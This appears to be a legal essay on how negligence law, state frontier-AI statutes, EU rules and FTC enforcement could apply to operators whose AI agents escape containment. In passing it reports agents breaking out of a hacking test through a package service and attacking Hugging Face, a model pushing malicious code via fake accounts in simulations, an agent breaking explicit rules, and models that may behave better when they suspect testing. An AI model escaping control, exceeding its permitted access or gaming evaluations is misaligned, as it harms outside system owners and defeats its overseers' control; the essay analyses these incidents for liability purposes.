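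Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. When Mythos 5 did not deliver an attack, the main explanation in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. This somewhat supports the view that network limits are more dependable than warnings, although the scenarios did not test such limits directly.

### Challenging the witness

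Suppose the hypothetical 200-run test comes from a plaintiff's witness who ran agents at a rival laboratory for three years. The defendant laboratory asks the judge to exclude her testimony.

The challenge to the expert's testimony is weakest on her qualifications. She has never worked on the defendant's systems, but she has run similar agents and knows how to isolate a network. The judge might still stop her from testifying about whether the company's executives cared about safety, because her experience doesn't help her assess that.

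The defendant would then ask what data the expert used. She needs the instructions the agent received, the exact version of the model, its settings, its tools and the logs of the original run. If she used a newer model or guessed at the instructions, her test might not rest on sufficient facts. If she had to guess because the defendant refused to hand something over, the judge should give the objection little weight.

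She should be able to show that the replay without precautions produced the kind of intrusion that actually happened, that she chose the conditions before seeing any results, and that she reported every run. She should also be able to say who decided what counted as an intrusion. Järviniemi and colleagues used a Claude model to simulate the internet and to classify the results, and they counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. That may be sensible for research, but a defence lawyer would want to know how often the classifier was wrong. The witness should have people check a random sample of runs without knowing which condition each came from. In England she should also disclose any use of AI in her work. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge there told expert witnesses to do this in November.

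A model tested on a simulated internet may behave differently if it works out that nothing is real, and may behave better if it suspects that someone is testing its conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models attacked less because of better training or because they recognised the test. Expert witnesses could have the same argument in front of a jury. The plaintiff's expert should report how often the model mentioned such suspicions, and whether the results change when she leaves those runs out.

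The most damaging issue could be whether the witness's test fits the facts. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal package service that they needed for their work. If the defendant's agents did the same, and the witness tested limits that cut off all outside access, her 90% figure applies to a precaution that would also have stopped the agents from doing their job. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when only the expert's word connects it to the data. She would have to rerun the test with the package service in place.

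If she did, and the limits still prevented most intrusions, a judge would probably let the jury hear the result. The judge should exclude any opinion that relies on the 20% figure to conclude that a warning would have saved the plaintiff. The jury would also need other evidence of breach, because a test run after the accident doesn't show what the operator knew beforehand, though it might show what the operator could have found out. If 200 simulated runs would have taken a weekend, the plaintiff can ask why nobody ran them before connecting the agent to the internet.

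### Missing logs and retired models

Without logs, an expert may not know where to start the replay, which precaution the agent got around, or whether the agent was the defendant's. AISI could read the models' full reasoning, but an ordinary customer may get only a shortened version, so a plaintiff should ask the developer for the full reasoning.

A newer model can be a poor substitute for a retired one. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while its close successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. An expert who tested the newer model instead could conclude that the accident was nearly impossible. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of the models it releases, but an expert also needs the surrounding software, and the websites the agent visited will have changed.

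People must preserve relevant evidence once they should reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to do so probably began no later than July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic records that a party loses because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them. If other sources can't replace the records and the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. But the judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them, not if it was merely careless.

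A company that never kept logs, or that deleted them every 30 days before anything went wrong, has usually not broken the duty to preserve evidence. A plaintiff could argue that running an agent without records was itself careless, since the October guidance tells operators to keep evidence. But the plaintiff would still have to prove causation, and the missing log did not cause the break-in unless someone would have read it in time to prevent it.

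The duty to preserve evidence generally covers only what a party controls. The six-person repair firm whose agent defrosted the wrong freezer can save its own instructions and records, but the software company controls the model and may replace it next month. The fish wholesaler's lawyer should write to both companies immediately and specify the model version, settings and logs to keep.

### When the accident is the evidence

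Courts can sometimes infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened, an inference lawyers call *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour had fallen out of a Liverpool warehouse and hit a passer-by named Byrne. He couldn't say what the people inside had done wrong, but the court let him claim because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. To rely on this inference, a plaintiff traditionally has to show that such accidents don't usually happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and that the plaintiff did not cause it.

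A laboratory that tests its own hacking agents on its own machines clearly controls them. If one of the agents got into a stranger's server, a jury might well infer carelessness, since the test was supposed to be closed. The laboratory would answer that its agents found flaws nobody knew about, which could happen to a careful operator too. But the law requires only that accidents of this kind usually involve negligence, not that they always do, and an expert could give evidence on that from earlier incidents. Few incidents have been recorded so far, but several of the known escapes involved open connections or missed warnings.

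The inference is weaker for everyday agents, because people who use coding agents with reasonable care may still see an occasional harmful mistake, and control is often split between a developer and an operator. California's supreme court relaxed the control requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), after a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, so the court required all of them to explain their conduct. A court might treat the repair firm and its software supplier the same way, although Ybarra was unconscious and in the care of the people he sued, while the wholesaler was a stranger to both companies. The doctrine would not help a victim who doesn't know whose agent broke in.

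In California, if a plaintiff establishes these conditions, the court presumes negligence, and the defendant must then produce evidence that it was careful or that its carelessness did not cause the harm. An operator can try to do this with complete logs, but it may have very little evidence to offer if it has lost them.

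## Using statutes to fix the standard

When two experts disagree about what a careful operator would have done, jurors can believe either one. A safety statute can settle the question in advance by requiring a specific precaution. If the defendant omitted that precaution without an excuse, many American courts treat the violation itself as a breach of the duty of care, a doctrine called negligence per se.

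### The buggy without lights

On the night of August 21, 1915, William Martin was driving a buggy toward Tarrytown, New York, with his wife Elizabeth beside him. A car came around a bend and hit the buggy, killing him. Elizabeth sued the driver, Samuel Herzog, for straying from his side of the road. Herzog responded that the buggy lacked the lights that state law required after dark. The trial judge told jurors that the missing lights did not necessarily make Martin negligent, and they found him blameless.

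In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the Court of Appeals of New York ruled against the plaintiff. Judge Cardozo called the unexcused lack of lights "negligence in itself" and held that jurors have "no dispensing power" to relax a duty that a statute imposes. Judges had made the fixed rule that he later rejected in *Pokora*, whereas legislators had made the rule on lights, and drivers could know it in advance.

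Cardozo treated causation as a separate question from negligence. The missing lights would not have caused the collision if street lamps had made the buggy easy to see, though jurors could infer that they did from a collision with an unlit buggy in the dark. Similarly, a laboratory that reports an agent's escape two weeks late may have broken the law, but the late report didn't cause the escape. It could only have caused harm that an earlier warning would have prevented.

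The statute must also aim at this kind of harm and protect this kind of victim. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep on deck without the pens that an animal health order required, and the sea washed them overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but their owner lost because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. (English law treats breach of a statutory duty as a separate claim from negligence, available only if Parliament meant to let victims sue.)

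Computer-crime statutes exist to stop intrusions, so they cover the victims and the harm at issue when an agent breaks into a computer system. But California's statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. A plaintiff can therefore use it to show negligence only by proving a knowing violation, and a plaintiff who can prove that has little need for a negligence claim.

Obeying a statute is usually only evidence of care, because legislators write for typical conditions and often set a minimum. *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892) arose after a train killed a man at a Detroit crossing with no flagman. The U.S. Supreme Court let jurors decide whether ordinary care required a flagman there, although no law did.

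### Three state laws on frontier AI

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Its law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

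All three cover "frontier developers", who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The six-person repair firm and a bank that runs thousands of agents on somebody else's model are both exempt.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required now | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
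| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Private suits under the law itself | Only the attorney general can seek penalties; employees can sue over retaliation | Creates no right to sue | Creates no right to sue |

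The duty most relevant to running agents requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risk that a model the developer uses internally gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

These laws target catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or evading its developer's control. The July attack involved both, but nobody was hurt, and the $100 million in computing that Hugging Face requested is a tenth of the $1 billion threshold.

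OpenAI may not have had to report the attack under SB 53. The law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to defeat their controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. California could argue that the escape was reportable because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

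### Why a published framework does not define care

Suppose one laboratory promises in its framework to halt every agent within a minute of a serious alert, and another promises to review serious alerts at a weekly meeting. Both have described their approach, and none of the three laws sets a maximum response time. The first laboratory violates its framework if it takes an hour to stop an agent, while the second can leave an agent running for six days without violating anything. A jury applying ordinary negligence would probably consider the second laboratory careless, not the first.

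The legislative findings in California's law state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. New York's findings are nearly identical, but neither law defines due care.

A stranger whose server the agent entered during that hour could still argue negligence per se, since the first laboratory broke a statutory duty to follow its framework. The claim would probably fail the test from *Gorris*, because the statute is about catastrophes and this was an ordinary intrusion. The stranger could answer that halting agents prevents intrusions of every size. If the agent had shut down hospitals and killed 60 people, the harm would be much closer to the kind the statute addresses.

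The effect of a violation would also vary by state. New York courts generally treat breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself. California courts presume negligence but let the defendant show that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. In Illinois, the violation is evidence of negligence that jurors can reject.

Courts disagree about whether to allow negligence per se when the legislature has withheld a right to sue under the statute. Defendants argue that it lets plaintiffs get around the legislature's decision. Plaintiffs reply that their claim is for ordinary negligence and only borrows its standard from the statute. All three AI laws support this reply because they preserve rights and remedies under existing law. In California, someone who lost money might also cite a violation of SB 53 in an Unfair Competition Law claim, as LASST did with the computer-crime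 statute. *A Rationale of Negligence Per Se* quotes a much more generous Kentucky statute, which lets anyone injured by the violation of "any statute" recover damages.

New York's financial regulator could write more precise rules. It has broad rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and might use it to specify how frameworks must deal with containment. But New York courts usually treat breach of an agency's rule as only some evidence of negligence. The RAISE Act also lets developers argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. A developer might try to describe its own agent as a factor, an argument that section 1714.46 would prevent in California.

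For now, these laws will probably help plaintiffs most by producing evidence. Plaintiffs can compare published frameworks to help establish custom, and a developer that weakens its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. The reports and risk summaries sent to the state are exempt from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can ask for the developer's own copies in discovery, and these could show that the developer foresaw an escape. Illinois auditors will examine a developer's internal controls and recommend improvements, and a developer that ignored a recommendation would have trouble claiming it had no warning. The auditors check whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, but they don't have to decide whether the framework is good enough.

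### Colorado's attempt to legislate reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of "high-risk" systems to "use reasonable care to protect consumers" from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and health care. Businesses using the systems had a similar duty. The act also required risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and a company that met its requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care.

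The duty never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations, and the legislature later postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing in part that "reasonable care" was unconstitutionally vague. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) notes that the Justice Department joined the suit, but the department's own complaint concerned only equal protection. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act while the court considered xAI's request to block it.

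On May 14 Governor Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. From January 2027 businesses must instead tell people when automated systems materially influence important decisions about them, and must explain unfavourable results. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

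No court ruled on whether the phrase was too vague. The vagueness objection has some force when the state can impose penalties, because a company needs to know beforehand what conduct it can be fined for. The objection is much weaker against negligence law, in which juries have applied an undefined standard of reasonable care since before Vaughan v. Menlove was decided in 1837.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the act's removed standards as vague, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls its detailed governance duties burdensome. Legislators who write "reasonable care" into a statute will probably always face this problem. If they leave the phrase undefined, a jury must still decide what it means, as it would have without the statute. If they define it in detail, companies will object to the cost.

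The repeal also didn't abolish ordinary negligence. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. The original duty concerned discrimination, so it would not have helped the owner of a server that an agent broke into.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act comes closer to specifying how operators, which it calls deployers, must run a system. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. A court could judge an operator's conduct against duties like these much more easily than against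 a duty to publish a framework.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk, so its operator would not have these duties even then. The act also largely excludes research and testing on models before their release, an exclusion that would probably have covered much of what OpenAI was doing in July.

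The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they must rely on national law. Section 823(2) of Germany's Civil Code, which closely resembles negligence per se, makes anyone who culpably breaks a law meant to protect another person liable for the damage. It can cover purely financial loss, which would help many victims of an intrusion, but it is unsettled whether the Act's duties for deployers count as such a law.

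The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier across the EU. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. That would have spared some plaintiffs the hypothetical 200-run test. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

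The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, which closely resembles the American test for negligence per se. But only individuals can claim, and a company that merely runs an agent is normally not its manufacturer. Hugging Face could not have used the directive, because it is a company and because OpenAI was running its own research agents, which it had not put on the market.

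### Safe harbours

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 rewards careful businesses with a defence to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To use the defence, a business must prove that it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 standards. The programme's required contents depend on the company's size and resources and on how sensitive its data is. The act expressly sets no minimum standard, so a business without such a programme is not automatically careless.

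Ohio's defence protects a business from claims over personal data it held. Hugging Face might use a similar defence if its customers sued it over the July attack, but OpenAI could not, because the data belonged to Hugging Face's customers.

A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have created a broader scheme for AI, in which the attorney general designated private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version gave certified developers a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 proposed giving developers immunity for some errors when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers published technical details about the model.

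Haykel (2025) sets out the case for such bargains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. A company with immunity from lawsuits has less reason to hide its problems from auditors, who may catch a danger before anyone is hurt. Haykel also notes that agents can do harm even without grossly negligent design, as when OpenAI's Operator bought the eggs despite safeguards against unauthorised purchases. Supporters add that specialists can update a certification standard much faster than courts can decide cases.

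The main objection to this bargain is that if the developer is immune, a stranger whose server an agent enters bears the loss and gets nothing from the developer's openness. Certifiers that depend on developers for fees may also compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Illinois bars its auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. A certificate can also go out of date, since a laboratory can change a model or open a network connection the day after the inspection.

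Haykel's third option, the "net", is a compensation scheme that pays victims without requiring proof of fault. Immunity would be much easier to defend if developers had to fund such a scheme. Without one, a weaker protection seems fairer. Connecticut's data-security law, for example, shields compliant businesses only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. A legislature could also limit a presumption of reasonable care to what the certifier had tested. A laboratory with a certificate for its closed network could not then rely on it to defend a failure to respond to alarms.

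### What Congress might change

Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* that on September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when the technology is misused. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Because the proposal extends to users, it could cover operators who did not build the model.

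The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. This would resolve the uncertainty over whether software is a product, but the classification suits companies that supply AI to others better than a laboratory testing its own unreleased model. In the autumn, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said the chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November election might be "remote". None of these proposals had become law by early December.

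Other proposals would displace state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up the task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration published a framework for national legislation. Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a federal law that would displace some state AI laws and give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Congress would then face the same problem as Colorado, and the duty would not cover a stranger whose server an agent enters, because the stranger is not a user.

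Congress can abolish a negligence claim by statute, which an executive order cannot do. Federal law can also displace a state claim that conflicts with it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier was badly hurt when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, and she argued that the car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems, so the Supreme Court held that federal law barred her claim.

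A federal decision not to regulate does not by itself displace state negligence claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a man's claim proceed after his wife fell from a boat and was killed by its propeller, even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards. Voluntary guidance, like the October document from NIST and its partners, should not displace negligence claims either, because it contains no requirements for state law to conflict with.

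The effect of any federal AI law on negligence claims will therefore depend heavily on its wording. The boating statute displaced any conflicting state "law or regulation", which the court read as not covering negligence claims, partly because another clause preserved them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The medical-device statute displaced state "requirements" that differed from federal ones, and the court held that these included negligence duties. If Congress used the medical-device wording for AI without a clause preserving negligence claims, and federal rules covered how to contain agents, someone harmed by an escaped agent might be unable to argue that reasonable care required more than those rules did.

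## Setting the standard through regulators' cases

Congress has never passed a general law on how companies must protect customers' data, but American companies have a fairly good idea of what they are supposed to do, largely because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has spent two decades bringing cases against companies with poor security. An agency could similarly build a standard for running AI agents by bringing cases, and the FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

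### Three conditions and a list of failures

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without listing any. The FTC once read "unfair" very broadly. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* recalls that the Washington Post called the agency the "national nanny", and that Congress refused to fund it until it reformed. The FTC adopted a narrower test in 1980, and Congress wrote a version of it into the act in 1994. A practice is now unfair only if it meets three conditions:

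- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

This test is close to the Hand formula, but it also considers whether the victims could reasonably have avoided the harm. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended harm, and it can act before anyone is hurt if injury is likely.

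Some agencies write detailed rules, as the securities regulator did for automated trading. This is slow for the FTC because Congress requires it to follow extra procedures before it can define an unfair practice by rule, so it mostly brings cases instead. Its 2005 case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of discount stores, shows the usual steps.

The FTC's staff investigated after thieves used card numbers from BJ's customers to make millions of dollars of fraudulent purchases. The commissioners then issued a complaint alleging that BJ's had left card data unencrypted, kept it longer than necessary, protected it with default passwords, failed to secure its wireless networks, and had no adequate way to detect intruders. The complaint alleged that these failures, "taken together", were an unfair practice.

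BJ's settled without admitting wrongdoing, under a consent order that required a security programme and an outside audit every two years for 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 order.

After more than 50 such cases, the FTC published *Start with Security* (2015), a guide that draws ten lessons from them. One is to limit administrative access, which Twitter had given to almost all its employees. Another is to divide a network and monitor what goes in and out, because intruders at the shoe retailer DSW could use one store's computers to reach those of other stores. The guide doesn't mention agents, but an operator who gives an agent an administrator's password and runs it on an undivided, unmonitored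 network is ignoring both lessons.

### Whether settlements can work like case law

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that these settlements work much like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. The FTC publishes its complaints and orders and usually stays consistent with them. Lawyers study them, as they would judgments, to predict what the agency will object to next. The FTC began by holding companies to their own privacy promises and gradually developed a minimum standard that applies even to companies that promise nothing. Solove and Hartzog also think the agency has been cautious, mostly adopting practices that the industry already accepted.

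Justin Hurwitz objects in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that the process lacks the features that give common law its authority. In a lawsuit, both sides argue, a judge explains who was right, and the loser can appeal. When the FTC settles a case, the complaint presents only its side, and no judge decides whether the practice was unfair. A company may settle even a weak case against it because fighting would cost more than the audits the settlement requires and would keep the breach in the news. The FTC can also pick defendants who are unlikely to fight, and its settlements don't bind it in later cases.

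Solove and Hartzog are right about how companies behave. A lawyer advising an operator wants to know what the FTC will sue over, and a complaint shows this whether or not a court would agree with it. But a jury deciding what reasonable care required should give a settlement much less weight than a contested ruling. The lists of failures in complaints are also hard to use as standards, because when the FTC alleges that five failures were unfair "taken together", nobody knows whether three would have been.

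### Wyndham and fair notice

The hotel company Wyndham did fight the FTC's case against it. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took card details from more than 619,000 customers, and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords, and failed to use firewalls. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required, so it was unfair to punish a company for guessing wrong.

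In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware let the FTC's case go ahead. Wyndham had warned that the FTC would next be suing supermarkets over banana peels, and the court replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped would hardly deserve immunity. Wyndham was entitled to fair notice only that its conduct could fail the statute's weighing of costs and benefits, and it was "not entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls". The court thought that risk should have been "painfully clear" at least after the second attack.

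The court also found that the FTC's earlier complaints gave companies some notice, because the commissioners had voted that the practices listed in them failed the test. But it agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were of little use, since companies admit no liability in them and the terms mostly cover what one company must do in future. That partly supports Hurwitz's argument. The case then settled, so no court decided whether Wyndham's security had been unfair.

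Under this reasoning, the FTC could sue an operator without first publishing a standard for agents. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it lacked notice, because it had seen its agents reach the internet in May and take over its package service in early July. A small firm whose coding agent did something nobody had seen before would have a better argument.

### LabMD and the order nobody could enforce

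LabMD was a small laboratory in Atlanta that tested samples for cancer. Its billing manager had installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on a work computer and accidentally shared a file containing the details of 9,300 patients. A security company called Tiversa found the file in 2008 and tried to sell its services to LabMD. LabMD refused, and the FTC later learned of the leak from Tiversa.

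LabMD didn't settle either. In 2016 the commissioners ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, which was the FTC's standard wording. LabMD had stopped taking new work by then, but it appealed.

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama assumed that LabMD's security had been unfair but struck down the FTC's order because it didn't require LabMD to stop any specific practice. The court imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of violating the order by leaving out some safeguard. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme included the safeguard, LabMD's expert would testify that it didn't, and the judge would have no basis in the order for deciding which expert was right. A judge who sided with the FTC would be adding a new term to the order after the fact, and might end up managing LabMD's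 security.

The two rulings are consistent. A general standard is enough for deciding whether past conduct was unfair, as it is in negligence cases. An order about future conduct has to be specific, because breaking it brings heavy penalties. Neither ruling binds the federal courts in California, where OpenAI is based. But a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national company that expects a vague order can appeal to the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta.

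The FTC changed its orders in response. Its consumer protection director, Andrew Smith, explained in January 2020 that new orders would name safeguards such as access controls, encryption and staff training. They also kept the general duty to have a security programme. A company that agrees to such an order normally gives up its right to challenge it in court, so the *LabMD* ruling helps companies most when they refuse to settle or when the FTC later tries to enforce the vague general duty.

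### Two draft orders for an agent operator

Suppose a laboratory let its agents get out of a hacking test and kept the test running after an alarm. The FTC could try to order this:

> The company shall maintain a programme reasonably designed to prevent its AI agents from entering other people's computers without permission.

This has the same defect as LabMD's order. An enforceable version might read as follows, with a "hacking test" defined as any run in which the company asks an agent to find or exploit security weaknesses. (The terms and figures are invented.)

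1. The company shall not start a hacking test unless the test network blocks every connection except to machines on a written list. No machine on the list may be able to reach the internet.
2. Before each test, someone who did not build the network shall try to reach ten outside addresses from inside it and record the results. If any attempt succeeds, the company shall not start the test.
3. Software shall compare every connection with the list as it happens. If an agent reaches an unlisted machine, the company shall halt every agent in the test within 15 minutes. It shall not restart the test until a named executive has signed a record of the cause and the repair.
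4. The company shall log every command and connection in storage that the agents cannot alter, and keep the logs for two years.
5. If an agent enters an outsider's computer, the company shall tell the owner within 72 hours of discovering it.

If the logs show that the agents ran for 40 minutes after reaching an unlisted machine, the company has broken the order, and no expert has to say what was reasonable. The second sentence of term 1 is a response to what happened in July. Without it, OpenAI could have complied by listing its package service, and the agents would still have got out through that service. The drawback is that the laboratory would have to download the packages beforehand. Term 3 has to require the monitoring because otherwise the company could avoid having to halt a test by not monitoring it.

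Much of this could come from the voluntary guidance that NIST and its partners issued in October. The duty to notify could also draw on a recent White House demand. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so a laboratory breaks no law merely by ignoring it. An FTC order could turn the demand into a duty, but it would need to replace "immediately" with a specific deadline.

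Specific terms can become outdated and can miss some risks. The order could still be in force in 2036, when fifteen minutes may look far too slow, although a company can ask the FTC to change the order. A laboratory could also obey all five terms and have its next accident in an activity other than a hacking test.

### The FTC's position in 2026

For most of the past two years the FTC has tried to do less about AI. In September 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Brinsa, he argued that a company selling a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses violates the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it unlawfully. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr (Bloomberg Law, *FTC to Avoid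 AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*, 2026). The same report quotes the current consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, saying there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules. In April Ferguson told senators that the FTC should not be an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026).

The July attack changed the emphasis. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said that nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to. He added that when companies claimed an AI had escaped human control, the audit trails showed it following instructions. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), he also suggested that developers should be liable for harm when the tests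 they instruct agents to run result in hacks.

His account of the facts is doubtful. OpenAI told its agents to pass a hacking test, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and the PocketOS agent broke explicit rules. But the FTC's unfairness test doesn't depend on what an agent was told, so it would apply even to a company that gave an agent too much access and no instructions.

The speech can be reconciled with the Rytr dissent because Rytr sold a tool that customers might misuse, while OpenAI was running its own agents and had seen them escape. The dissent would still protect the software company that sold the repair firm its agent, unless the company had reason to know what the agent might do to strangers' equipment.

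Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, thinks Ferguson's insistence on audit trails creates "a de facto federal standard" under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task. This overstates the effect of one chairman's remarks at a conference. In *Wyndham*, notice came from complaints the commissioners had voted to issue. The remarks are much weaker notice than that, though still a good reason to keep logs.

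The FTC's inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and the agency confirmed it on September 30. An FTC official told Reuters that the inquiry covered the whole industry and that Ferguson had been worried about the companies before the Hugging Face attack. The official also said that METR, which has reviewed incidents for both laboratories, would be among those receiving demands.

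On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News but would not say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). By early December the FTC had announced no complaint or settlement.

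The legal basis is the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. In 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 for a ten-year resolution that lets its staff use compulsory demands in AI investigations, according to a New Hampshire Banking Department notice. The 2026 demands may rest on that resolution, though the FTC has not confirmed this.

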